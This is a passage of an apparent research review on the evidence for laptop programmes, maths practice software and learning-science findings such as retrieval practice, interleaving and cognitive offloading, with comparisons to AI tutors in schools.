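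Those intervals are about twice as wide as the Peruvian ones, so the study does not rule out a useful gain or a worrying loss. The children had also owned their laptops for less than nine months on average. Centro Ceibal, which runs the programme, helped pay for the research, but such funding would normally bias a study towards a positive result, and de Melo and colleagues did not report one.

In an October 2009 survey, however, 86% of school principals said that Plan Ceibal had improved learning in their school, and the same share said that it had made pupils more motivated in class. They may have been right about motivation, which the tests did not measure. But their opinion is weaker evidence about learning than a comparison with similar children who had no laptop.

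*Technology and Educational Choices* (Yanguas, 2020) compared age groups young enough to receive a Ceibal laptop with those who had just missed it, and found no rise in educational attainment. Before the programme, private school students had more access to computers and stayed in education longer than public school students. Ceibal closed the gap in computer access but not the gap in schooling. Among those who reached university, students who had received a laptop as children were less likely to enrol in science and technology. Comparing age groups gives weaker evidence than assigning laptops by lottery, because successive groups face different economic conditions and university systems when they leave school, so the result on subject choice needs confirmation elsewhere.

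A systematic review, *What works to improve early grade literacy in Latin America*, combined the Uruguayan study with two Peruvian trials. The pooled effect on reading was small and negative, at −0.06 SD (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.00). The reviewers advised caution because the Uruguayan children were not randomly assigned. Even so, the pooled result makes a substantial gain in reading very unlikely.

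### Maine

Maine's programme is older than OLPC, but Papert influenced both. He lived in Maine and advised its governor, Angus King, who proposed giving a laptop to every seventh-grader. The Maine Learning Technology Initiative began in 2002 and added eighth grade a year later. Maine paid Apple about $37 million over four years for some 36,000 laptops for students and teachers, plus wireless networks and support. That is roughly $1,000 per laptop, five times the price of an XO. Students had a word processor and a web browser, and their schools were far better equipped than those in rural Peru.

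David Silvernail and colleagues at the University of Southern Maine evaluated the programme for the state. Much of their early work relied on surveys, in which teachers and students were positive about the laptops. Their best-known result comes from *Maine's Middle School Laptop Program* (2007), in which Silvernail and Gritter compared eighth-graders' scores on the state writing test in 2000, before the laptops, with scores in 2005. The share of students who met the state's standard rose from 29% to 41%, and the average score rose by about a third of an SD. Students who used their laptops throughout the writing process also scored higher than those who did not.

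Silvernail and Gritter also found that students who wrote the test by hand did about as well as those who typed it. If the laptops caused the improvement, it carried over to writing by hand. A plausible explanation is that a word processor makes drafts easy to change, so students may revise more often and get more practice, while still having to choose every word themselves.

But the study cannot establish that the laptops caused the improvement, because every public school received them and Maine had no comparison group. The students of 2005 were also different children from those of 2000, and they had gone through school during a period of new federal testing requirements. If better writing lessons alone would have raised the share meeting the standard from 29% to 39%, the laptops would account for only 2 of the 12 points. If the share would otherwise have fallen, the laptops would account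 for a gain of more than 12 points.

Comparing heavy and light users in 2005 does not solve the problem either, because students who enjoy writing probably revise more on any machine. Maine could have learned much more by giving laptops to half its schools a year before the other half, as Uruguay did by accident.

### Explanations for the weak results

Researchers have offered several explanations for why the laptops did so little for maths and reading. They measured many of the proposed causes, such as how many teachers attended training, but rarely tested whether changing them would have raised scores.

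Teacher training is the most common explanation. In the first Peruvian trial, 71% of teachers in laptop schools had attended a 40-hour course, but the training does not seem to have achieved much. When Cueto and colleagues surveyed 140 schools in 2013, teachers in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training than those in comparison schools, but they were no better at using the XO, an ordinary computer or the internet. In Uruguay, training for classroom teachers was optional. The claim that better training would have raised scores is an inference. Cristia and colleagues found no sign that pupils of trained teachers improved more, although the training was not randomly assigned. The most direct support for the claim comes from Maine, where Silvernail and Buffington reported that two years of training in using the laptops to teach maths changed teachers' practice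 and improved students' maths scores.

A closely related explanation is that the laptops had little to do with lessons. Peru's XO had no software that followed the maths or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on which program to use for which topic. Four years into the programme, teachers in comparison schools used computers in class for 3.7 hours a week, and teachers in laptop schools used them for about 0.8 hours more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In Uruguay, almost half the pupils said they used the laptop in maths less than once a week, and 68% said its main use in class was searching the internet. Looking up facts gives pupils no practice in maths, so a rise in maths scores would have been surprising.

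Laptops may even have made some teaching worse. *The Effect of One Laptop Per Child on Teachers' Pedagogical Practices* (Yamada, Lavado and Montenegro, 2016) used data from a randomized trial in Peru and found that laptops made teachers 6 to 13 percentage points less likely to use student-centred, cooperative methods, which One Laptop Per Child's founders had hoped laptops would encourage.

Game use is easier to check because the XO kept records. In the first Peruvian trial, games made up 18% of the programs that pupils opened, music 14%, and standard programs such as the word processor and browser about 45%. The later survey found that laptops raised the share of pupils using computers at school for entertainment by 14 percentage points, from 52%. Children played, but there is little evidence that play displaced study. Pupils with laptops spent as much time on homework and reading as those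 without. They didn't read more, despite the 200 books. Distraction could still explain the lower effort that teachers reported in Lima.

Breakage was too rare to explain the early results. About 13% of the laptops in the first trial had malfunctioned at some point, roughly half of those had been repaired, and only 0.3% of the laptops had been stolen. Fear of breakage was a bigger problem, because it led schools and parents to stop children from taking laptops home. But the Lima children had laptops at home and did no better at school.

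The effect of poor connections is harder to judge. Almost none of the rural Peruvian schools had internet access, with or without laptops, so the trials there cannot show what it would have added. In Uruguay, 87% of principals had internet at their school, but 83% said that fewer than half the pupils could connect at once, which makes it hard to plan online activities for a whole class. Cueto and colleagues cite two further studies from Peru. A trial in Lima found that laptops with internet access at home had no short-term effect on achievement. Lakdawala and colleagues followed primary schools after they got internet access and found gains of 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. Schools may need years to make use of a connection, although that study did not assign access by lottery.

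Of these explanations, the strongest seems to be that the laptops were not linked to lessons. It fits both countries, including Uruguay, where children had internet access and took their laptops home. It also fits later experience in Uruguay and Maine, where exercise programs gave pupils specific maths practice on the laptops they already had.

### How far the comparison with AI tutors holds

The closest parallel with AI tutors is that the laptop programmes in Peru and Uruguay provided access without a teaching plan. Both countries got a laptop to each child, which was difficult, but lessons went on much as before. AI tutors are easier to distribute, because a ministry only has to open accounts, so it is also easier to mistake distribution for progress. Estonia has gone further than Peru did by organising groups of teachers to work out how AI fits their subjects. Even there, only 29% of invited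 students used the official app in May 2026, a lower share than the Peruvian pupils who had used their laptop in the previous week. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Peruvian pupils often used their laptops during lessons, but they suggest that making time for the technology in the school day matters more than providing free accounts.

A guided tutor also has an advantage over the XO, because it provides some teaching even when the teacher has no plan. The XO's word processor could not show a child why a sum was wrong. The near-zero effects in Peru are therefore a poor forecast of the effects on students who use a guided tutor regularly.

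The laptop programmes are not comparable to AI tutors on dependence, because a laptop could not do the homework. The XO's calculator could do sums, and a Uruguayan child could copy a paragraph from a website, but the laptops could not solve a word problem or write an essay on a set question. Children therefore had few chances to hand over the thinking that their schoolwork was meant to exercise. The laptop studies provide good evidence about what happens when schools make little use of a new tool, but very little about what happens when students rely on one too much. Peruvian children did no worse in eighth-grade exams, but that result is no reason to expect the same with general-purpose chatbots.

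Low use of the laptops meant something different from low use of an AI tutor today, because a Peruvian child whose school kept the XO laptop in a cupboard had no chatbot to use instead and did the homework by hand.

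## Practice software added to school computers

Maine and Uruguay later added practice software to the laptops their students already had. These programs set exercises, mark them and show prepared hints, but contain no chatbot. Students with and without the software had the same laptops, so researchers could study the effect of the exercises separately from that of the laptops.

### How the software works

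Suppose a seventh-grader has to find the price of a $40 shirt after a 15% discount. The student works on paper and types 25. The program compares this with the stored answer, 34, immediately marks it wrong and offers a prewritten hint, such as "First find 15% of 40". Some programs also store common wrong answers. If 25 is one of them, the program can explain that the student took off 15 dollars instead of 15 percent. The student tries again and then gets another problem.

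Programs differ most in how they choose that next problem. ASSISTments, which Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts provides free to schools, leaves most of the choice to teachers, who assign exercises from their own textbook. They can also assign sets that require several correct answers in a row (three, for example) before the student moves on, and the program can retest the skill one and two weeks later. Uruguay's adaptive maths platform, PAM, has about 100,000 exercises. When a student fails a series, PAM suggests something easier, reviews the earlier material the student seems to lack, and then returns to the original topic. Mindspark, an Indian program, starts with a diagnostic test and adjusts the level after every activity, regardless of the student's school grade.

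The main limitation of practice software is that its hints are written in advance. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) point out in *One Click Away* that the software can mark an answer wrong and show a standard hint, but it cannot discuss the mistake with the student. An AI tutor can, but practice software makes the work harder to avoid. A student can guess repeatedly, or read the solution if the program shows one, but a mastery rule still requires the student to solve several similar problems to finish the set.

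### ASSISTments in Maine and North Carolina

Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, chose Maine for their trial because every seventh-grader there had a laptop to take home. They paired similar schools and randomly chose which would use ASSISTments for maths homework and which would continue as usual. Teachers spent a year learning to use the program, and the researchers then measured its effect on the next year's seventh-graders, 2,850 students in 43 schools.

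Students learned immediately whether each answer was right. Before the next lesson, teachers could see how each student had done on each problem. They could also see the percentage of students who got each problem right and the most common wrong answers. Teachers had five days of training over two summers and visits from a coach, which encouraged them to spend class time on the problems many students had missed. The software therefore changed the lesson as well as the homework, which Peru's laptops had hardly done.

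At the end of the year, students took a standardized maths test in printed booklets. Those in ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher, enough to move a middle student from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. Calculated from the published figures, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.05 to 0.31 SD. Students who started in the lower half gained 0.29 SD, and those in the upper half gained 0.12 SD. On average, students in ASSISTments schools used the program for only 14 hours over the year and answered 967 problems in that time.

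The trial cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the teacher training. Some earlier experiments that Roschelle and colleagues describe suggest that quick marking helps by itself. In one, 63 students all typed their homework answers into a computer, and those who got feedback immediately did better on a later test than those who got it from their teacher the next day. But that experiment lasted two days, and the groups differed in who gave the feedback as well as when.

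*Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger trial in North Carolina that gives rare evidence on whether the gains last. The researchers randomly assigned 63 schools and again allowed teachers a practice year. Covid closed the schools in March 2020, partway through the year the trial was meant to measure, and the state cancelled its maths test. According to the Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*, 43% of the teachers with ASSISTments kept using it remotely. A year later, at the end of eighth grade, students from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 SD higher on the state test than students from the other schools.

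Students took this test long after the programme had ended, so the gain cannot be a temporary boost from having the software. But eighth-grade teachers were free to use ASSISTments on their own, and a third of the original students had no eighth-grade score, though the share was nearly the same in both groups. An online test that the researchers gave in spring 2020 as a substitute showed no significant difference, according to the What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025). An effect that appears only a year later is odd, although a test taken online during school closures is probably a poor measure. Two of the paper's five authors, Neil and Cristina Heffernan, run ASSISTments, so it is reassuring that the Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, accepted the trial's design without reservations.

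Weaker students gained more in the Maine trial, while in North Carolina there were signs that stronger students did, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024). Arnold Ventures is a philanthropic organisation that helped fund the North Carolina trial. The summary puts the cost of ASSISTments at under $100 per student, less than half of what Estonia budgeted per student for AI Leap's pilot year.

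### Uruguay's adaptive maths platform

Plan Ceibal offered PAM to every primary school in July 2013 and let teachers decide whether to use it. In the sample that researchers followed, the share of children who did at least one exercise rose slowly, from 21% in 2013 to 48% in 2016.

Children were not assigned to PAM by lottery, so Perera and Aboal's *The Impact of a Mathematics Computer-Assisted Learning Platform* (2018) used reading scores to separate the effect of PAM from that of keen students and good teachers. They had maths and reading results for 2,143 third graders at the end of 2013, and for the same children three years later. A motivated child, or one with a generally better teacher, should improve faster in both subjects, whereas maths software should affect only maths. Children who used PAM in 2016 had gained 0.30 SD more in maths than non-users, but only 0.05 SD more in reading.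 After adjusting for reading gains, earlier scores, family background and type of school, they estimated an effect of about 0.2 SD, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.37. The benefit was larger for poorer children.

Children's maths scores rose by about 2.6 SD over the three years, so 0.2 SD is about a quarter of a year's progress. That is still much more than the laptops alone produced in Uruguay, where de Melo and colleagues found no detectable gain.

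The reading comparison cannot correct for teachers who are particularly good at maths and also like PAM, as Perera and Aboal acknowledge. In their data, children who did 1 to 20 exercises in 2016 were 0.19 SD ahead of non-users, and those who did more than 40 were 0.27 SD ahead. Twenty exercises can hardly account for most of the gain. Some of those children may have used PAM more in earlier years, but part of the estimated 0.2 SD probably comes from their teachers. The Maine result is more reliable, and it is reassuring that the two are so similar.

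### Mindspark in India

The largest gains come from Delhi, where ordinary lessons were far above most students' level. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) studied 619 students from five public schools who had applied to attend after-school centres. A lottery gave about half of them free places. Sessions ran for 90 minutes, six days a week, split equally between the Mindspark software and a small group where an instructor helped with homework. After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the other applicants on paper tests, even though they attended only 58% of sessions on average.

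Students had so much to gain because they started far behind. On Mindspark's diagnostic test, the average sixth-grader was about two and a half grades behind in maths, and the average ninth-grader four and a half. Students in the same grade were spread over five or six grade levels, so no single lesson could have suited them all. In the comparison group, the weakest third made no measurable progress during those months. Mindspark mostly gave students maths from earlier grades, and they improved only on questions from earlier grades. Their marks in school maths exams, which followed the official curriculum, did not rise significantly, so a ministry that looked only at those exams would have concluded that the maths programme had failed.

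The winners also had up to nine more hours of teaching a week, which could explain some of the gain. Muralidharan and colleagues think the software caused most of it, because a separate trial of after-school group tutoring in Delhi, with more time and no software, found no effect. That is a fair argument, but it relies on comparing two different programmes.

In Rajasthan, researchers later tested Mindspark within the normal school timetable. The trial covered 80 schools with about 6,500 students, and each school that got Mindspark also got a computer lab and someone to run it, according to J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports gains of 0.22 SD in maths and 0.20 SD in Hindi after 18 months. These gains are good for a government programme, but the maths gain was smaller than in Delhi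 even though the period was four times as long. Use fell when the programme cut the labs' staffing in its third year, and recovered after the organisers worked with schools to fix the problems.

The effect of software also depends on whether it adds to good teaching or replaces it. IndiaSpend's *Tech, If Used Correctly, Could Transform Learning in India’s Govt Schools* cites a programme in Gujarat that replaced some regular lessons with computer exercises and lowered test scores.

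### The usual effect, and the 5 percent problem

The Delhi result is an exception to the usual effect of maths practice software in field experiments, which Oreopoulos and Low put at 0.05 to 0.20 SD. ASSISTments' effect was near the top of that range in Maine and in the middle in North Carolina.

Companies often publish higher figures. One reason, Laurence Holt explains in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), is that the figures cover only students who used the software as recommended. Khan Academy, a maths practice website, reported a gain of 0.26 SD in a study of 99 American school districts, but only for the 4.7% of students who used it for at least the recommended 30 minutes a week. Studies of its competitors DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 SD, also for students who followed the recommendations, and Holt says the share who did so was similarly low.

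Such figures are a poor guide to the average gain across a school system. If Khan Academy caused the whole 0.26 SD gain and did nothing for everyone else, the average across all students would be about 0.01 SD. It probably did not cause the whole gain, because keen students might have improved as much with a workbook.

The ASSISTments trials avoid this problem because they report intention-to-treat effects. The average student in Maine used the software for fourteen hours over a 36-week school year, or about 23 minutes a week, which would not have met Khan Academy's recommendation. Students did not need to be heavy users to benefit. It seems to have mattered more that nearly everyone did some practice, because the teacher had set it as homework and would go over it in class. This fits Holt's report that differences in the use of DreamBox depended more on teachers and schools than on students'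 preferences.

Some students also use practice software without learning much from it. Stacy Marple, a researcher Holt interviewed, watched a girl click each possible answer in turn because she did not understand the question. In another class, few students watched the explanatory videos, because the program counted watching one as a hint and took off points.

A chatbot does not necessarily solve the problem of low use. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI maths tutor available to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona in 2025–26. About half of them solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

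### What to compare an AI tutor with

An AI tutor should have to raise scores more than practice software does, not just more than lessons without software. Any school with enough devices for an AI tutor could use them for practice software instead, at low cost and with much less risk that students will get it to do their homework. Suppose an AI tutor raises maths scores by 0.15 SD compared with ordinary lessons, and practice software would have raised them by 0.12 SD. The AI tutor has then added 0.03 SD to the 0.12 SD that comes from regular exercises with quick marking.

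The same product can look very effective or ineffective depending on the comparison group. In Delhi, many comparison students could not follow their lessons. In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, many comparison students were already using practice programs such as Waggle and IXL, so the AI tutor had much less room to make a difference. An effect of 0.06 SD there could be more impressive than one of 0.15 SD where comparison students had no practice software.

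This standard is easiest to apply in maths, where exercises have definite answers that a simple program can mark. Practice software cannot do much with a history essay, so in subjects like history the realistic alternative to an official AI tutor is ordinary teaching plus whatever chatbot students already use at home.

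## Laboratory research on effort and lasting memory

ASSISTments makes students produce answers and can test the same skill again a week or two later. Psychologists have studied both kinds of practice for decades, mostly in laboratories. Both are desirable difficulties, and the experiments help explain why performance during practice is an unreliable guide to learning.

### Why easy recall can mislead

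In 1992 Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed that every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now. Storage strength is how well the person has learned it, which depends on how firmly it connects with other things they know. A wifi password read a minute ago has high retrieval strength and low storage strength, so it is easy to type now but forgotten by next week. The name of a primary school teacher may be the reverse, slow to come back but easy to recall for months after one reminder.

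Practice scores reflect only retrieval strength. According to the theory, recalling something adds to its storage strength, and adds more when recall is difficult. A student gains little by repeating a formula ten seconds after reading it, because it is still in mind, and much more by recalling it with some effort a week later. Keeping the answer easily available, such as by placing a solved example just above the exercise, therefore raises the practice score but removes most of the effort that would have made the memory last. Some forgetting between sessions is useful because it makes the next recall more difficult.

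Learning can also continue while performance stays flat. Bjork and Bjork cite old experiments in which animals seemed to have learned nothing until the researchers introduced a reward, and studies of motor skills in which people kept learning while fatigue held their performance down. Researchers can't measure storage strength directly, so they infer it from a delayed test.

### Retrieval practice

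The best-known evidence comes from *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006). In the first experiment, 120 American undergraduates learned two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They read each passage for seven minutes. Then they reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down everything they could remember from the other on a blank sheet. Nobody told them what they had missed. A third of the students took a final recall test after five minutes, a third after two days and a third after a week. Each passage contained 30 ideas, and the score was the share a student recalled.

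The second experiment gave 180 students four practice periods. One group read a passage in all four, another read it in three and then recalled it once, and the third read it in one and recalled it in the other three.

| Practice | After 5 minutes | After 2 days | After 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: read twice | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Experiment 1: read once, recalled once | 75% | 68% | 56% |
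| Experiment 2: read in four periods | 83% | – | 40% |
| Experiment 2: read in three, recalled once | 78% | – | 56% |
| Experiment 2: read in one, recalled three times | 71% | – | 61% |

In both experiments, students who reread the passage remembered more after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but clearly less after a week. A teacher who tested the class at the end of the lesson would therefore have chosen rereading, the worse method for lasting memory. In the second experiment, the students who only read went through the passage about 14 times, while those who recalled it three times had read it about three times. A week later, the rereaders had lost roughly half of what they knew at the end of practice.

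The first experiment is the fairer comparison. In the second, recall periods lasted ten minutes and reading periods five, so the group that recalled three times practised for 35 minutes and the group that only read practised for 20. Both experiments ended with the task the recall groups had practised, writing down a passage from memory. Schools often want students to use what they know on a new problem, which is harder. Reading still matters. In Karpicke and Roediger (2007), *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, students learned lists of words. A week later, students who had been tested repeatedly remembered more than those who had studied repeatedly, but those who had alternated between the two remembered the most.

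### Spacing, generating and mixing

Spacing means spreading practice over days or weeks instead of doing it all at once. Solving ten equations on Monday will probably produce a better score that evening than solving five on Monday and five the following week, but the second plan usually leads to better scores a month later. *Spaced and Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Rohrer and Hartwig, 2023) reports benefits in randomized studies of maths students from first grade to college, often with several weeks between practice and test. However, one recent laboratory experiment on maths found no benefit from spacing.

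The generation effect is the memory advantage of producing an answer over reading it. People who see "hot – c___" and fill in "cold" tend to remember the word better than people who read "hot – cold". Kornell and colleagues found in 2009 that even failed attempts to retrieve an answer improve memory for it, provided the learner then sees the correct one. A tutor that asks for a guess before explaining can therefore help students remember the answer even when the guess is wrong.

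Mixing problem types, which researchers call interleaving, matters most in maths. When a worksheet contains only percentage-discount problems, students know the method before they read the question. On a mixed sheet, they have to work out what kind each problem is, as they will in an exam. Mixing also spaces out practice of each type.

Doug Rohrer and colleagues tested mixed practice with 787 seventh-graders in Florida. Over about four months, students did eight worksheets covering expressions, inequalities, graphs and circles. Some classes got the four types of problem mixed, and others got the same problems grouped by type. Every class then did the same mixed review sheet and took an unannounced test about a month later. The classes with mixed worksheets scored 62% and the others 38%, according to the What Works Clearinghouse's review of *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics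 Practice* (2020), which accepted the design without reservations. The difference was 0.83 standard deviations, by the figures in the US Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*.

That is a very large effect for rearranging worksheets, and larger trials have not matched it. *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (Matlen, 2026) reports preliminary results from a repeat of the study in eight American school districts, with the worksheets on ASSISTments. Among 813 students, those given mixed practice were 0.18 SD ahead four weeks after the practice ended, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

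A trial in Nigeria raises more serious doubts, because it ran for a whole school year. In *A Year of Desirable Difficulties*, Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 62 low-cost private schools to mixed or grouped maths practice in grade five. Teachers follow lesson scripts on a tablet, so the researchers could change the exercises and keep almost everything else the same. On end-of-term tests, taken on average about a month after pupils had met a topic, pupils given mixed practice scored 0.28 SD higher than those given grouped practice. On a test of the whole year's material, the lead was only 0.03 SD (confidence interval −0.28 to 0.34), whereas the researchers would have expected 0.24 SD from the term results.

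The interval is wide enough to include a useful gain. The pupils with grouped practice also had weekly revision lessons and regular exams that covered earlier terms, which gave them a good deal of spacing and retrieval and may have let them catch up. But the result makes it harder to predict a year of schooling from a laboratory session, and it means that a test after a month can still be too early. It also suggests that the same difficulty doesn't suit every pupil. On the term tests, pupils who started 1 SD below average gained 0.54 SD and those who started 1 SD above it gained 0.16 SD. On the final test, the best scores were lower with mixed practice than with grouped practice.

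### Why students misjudge their own learning

In the second experiment, Roediger and Karpicke asked students after practice to rate from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week. Those who had only read it were the most confident, averaging 4.8 against 4.0 for those who had recalled it three times, but they remembered the least a week later. The passage felt familiar by the fourth reading, and they mistook that familiarity for knowledge.

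Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found the same mistake in real lessons. They randomly split students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. For a class on static equilibrium, one group heard a lecture from an experienced instructor who explained how to solve each problem. The other group tried the same problems in small teams before the instructor showed the solution. The groups swapped methods for the next class, on fluids. The handouts and content were identical, and each of the two instructors taught one class with each method.

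After each class the students took a 12-question test and rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". They scored higher after the classes where they had tried the problems first, but felt that they had learned more from the lectures. The instructors repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result, with almost 150 students taking part in all, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. In interviews, students called the problem-solving classes disjointed and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes.

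Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent explanation made the material seem easier than it was. However, students took the test straight after the lesson, so the study did not measure how long the advantage lasted. Each student also had only one class of each kind, late in a course they were used to. The researchers expect students to notice the benefit of active classes over a whole semester.

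Experience does seem to affect how students judge their own learning. In the trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students who already had a degree and a year of medical training felt they learned more in the active sessions. But Yan, Bjork and Bjork (2016) note in *On the Difficulty of Mending Metacognitive Illusions* that learners tend to think mixed practice is worse even after it has improved their own results.

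This makes the Estonian complaints about Iti hard to interpret. Students would probably say that a tutor asks too many questions whether the questions made them do useful work or were pointless. Satisfaction ratings can't separate the two cases, though they help predict whether students will keep using the tutor.

### Worked examples and productive failure

Harder practice is not always better. Bjork called these difficulties desirable because learners can overcome them, and a beginner often can't.

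A student who has just met equations and has no method for solving 3(x + 2) = 21 may try numbers at random, or multiply out the bracket and forget what to do next. This searching takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and leaves little attention for learning the method. A worked example shows the method directly, which is to divide both sides by 3 to get x + 2 = 7 and then subtract 2 to get x = 5. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper compared algebra students who alternated between studying an example and solving a similar problem with students who solved every problem themselves. The students who had studied examples then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but they had no advantage on problems that needed a different method.

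The advantage of worked examples shrinks as students improve, and can reverse. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues followed trade apprentices learning to program industrial equipment and found that worked examples were better at first. Once the apprentices had some experience, they learned more from solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. It probably happens because skilled students gain nothing from reading steps they already know and miss the practice of working them out.

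Most of these studies compared examples with solving problems without help. Examples have less of an advantage over software that gives hints and feedback. In three studies with a computer tutor, students who alternated examples with tutored problems learned no more than students who only solved tutored problems, but they learned more efficiently. A later comparison also found examples the most efficient method, and found no sign that beginners and more advanced students needed different treatment. So the reversal is well established in some subjects, but a designer can't assume it will appear at a particular point in every course.

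Research on "productive failure" seems to contradict the advice to start beginners on examples. Manu Kapur, who coined the term, had ninth-graders invent their own ways to measure how much a set of numbers varies before a teacher taught them the standard deviation. Almost none found it themselves. Other students had the lesson first and then solved problems. Both groups ended up equally good at calculating a standard deviation, but those who had struggled first understood the idea better and applied it better to new problems. Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies of this kind in 2021 and found that problem solving before teaching had an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations, although the results for children in grades two to five favoured teaching first.

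The two lines of research conflict less than they appear to, because Sweller's students were learning a procedure while Kapur's were learning what a concept is for. Kapur's students also knew enough about averages and graphs to make sensible attempts, and a teacher then compared those attempts with the correct method. A student who fails to solve a problem at home and never sees the solution misses the comparison that made failure productive for Kapur's students.

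### The assistance dilemma

In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who developed maths practice software at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the question of when a tutor should give information and when it should withhold it. With too much help, students have nothing left to practise, and with too little they get stuck, waste time or learn a wrong method. Koedinger and Aleven reviewed experiments with their software and concluded that how to balance the two remained a fundamental open problem.

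A calculation with invented numbers shows why no single amount of help is right in every case. Suppose a student gains 10 points of lasting skill from solving a problem alone, 6 from solving it after a hint, none from failing, and always 2 from carefully studying the solution. The expected gain from an attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the points for success.

| Student | No help | One hint | Full solution |
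|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | 20% × 6 = 1.2 | 2 |
| Partly skilled | 30% × 10 = 3 | 80% × 6 = 4.8 | 2 |
| Skilled | 90% × 10 = 9 | 100% × 6 = 6 | 2 |

The beginner should study the solution, the partly skilled student should get a hint, and the skilled student should work alone. A general-purpose chatbot that gives everyone the full solution suits only the beginner, and only if the beginner studies it instead of copying it. A tutor that never gives solutions doesn't suit the beginner either. The table understates the value of failed attempts, since Kornell and Kapur both found that they can help if the answer follows. Accounting for this would strengthen the case for trying before getting help.

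The research therefore leads to some fairly definite predictions about tutors, which researchers have begun to test with AI. The first is that students will learn more when the tutor requires an attempt before it helps, because the attempt strengthens the memory. Even a poor attempt helps, provided the tutor follows it with the correct answer. Complete beginners are a partial exception, since they may do better if they first see a worked example and then have to solve a similar problem without looking at it.

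Help should also shrink as the student's skill grows. A tutor might show the whole method for the first equation, leave out the last step of the second, and give only a hint on the fourth. The tutor needs a good estimate of what the student can do alone, and a correct answer produced with three hints is poor evidence of that. Students can't reliably make the adjustment themselves, because the level of help that feels best is usually too high.

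Finally, a tutor should bring back old material, mixed with new, after enough time for some forgetting. This is the prediction an ordinary chatbot is least likely to satisfy, because it answers whatever the student asks about today, and few students ask to review last month's work. The tutor would have to record what each student has practised and start the review itself. How much this helps will depend on the school. In the Nigerian classrooms, where teachers already reviewed old material every week, a year of mixed practice made no detectable difference to results on the final test.

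## Laboratory research on handing mental work to a tool

Retrieval practice makes students search their own memory. Most tools spare people that search, which is much of their appeal. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note, a search engine or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) reviewed research on behaviour as simple as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Chatbots can take over far more, since a student can now offload the reading, reasoning and writing for an assignment in one message.

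### When people offload, and what they fail to store

People hand more mental work to a tool when they have a lot to remember and when the tool is close at hand. In Gilbert's experiments, people who doubted their memory also set more reminders, even when their memory was as good as anyone else's. For the same reason, a student who wrongly believes an equation is too hard will probably turn to a chatbot too early.

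Handing mental work to a tool has an immediate benefit. A written list is more reliable than memory and frees attention for other things. In 2015 Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had people study two computer files of words, one after the other. Participants remembered the second file better if they had saved the first before opening the second.

The drawback is that people remember less of what they have saved. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* describes experiments in which researchers secretly added items to the information people had saved. People rarely noticed, and often later remembered the added items as part of the original information. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay may have the same difficulty noticing a false claim in it.

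How much this matters depends on whether the person already has the skill. Risko and Gilbert give the example, reported by Gizmodo, of an accountant who uses a calculator. The accountant learned to divide long ago and loses little. A nine-year-old who uses one for a page of division exercises gets the same answers but misses the practice. Established skills may also fade with disuse. Contractor and Reyes cite an observational study which found signs that doctors who perform colonoscopies became less skilled after routinely working with AI. Unlike an experienced doctor, though, a beginner may never build a skill to fall back on.

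Schools have had this debate before, about calculators. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators had not held back students' mathematical skills, although the results were mixed when students took tests without one. That is mildly reassuring, but a chatbot can also decide what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the student.

### The Google effect

The best-known claim about offloading to computers comes from Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who published four experiments in *Science* in 2011. In the first, people answered hard trivia questions and then named the colours of various words. They were slower with words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that difficult questions made people think of computers. In another, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save the statements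 later recalled fewer of them than those who believed it would erase them. People also remembered which folder a statement was in better than they remembered the statement. Journalists called this the Google effect.

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, mostly with much larger samples, including the colour-naming one, which did not replicate. They did not repeat the experiments on saving and erasing. Schooler and Storm did in 2021, and found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the computer to keep it.

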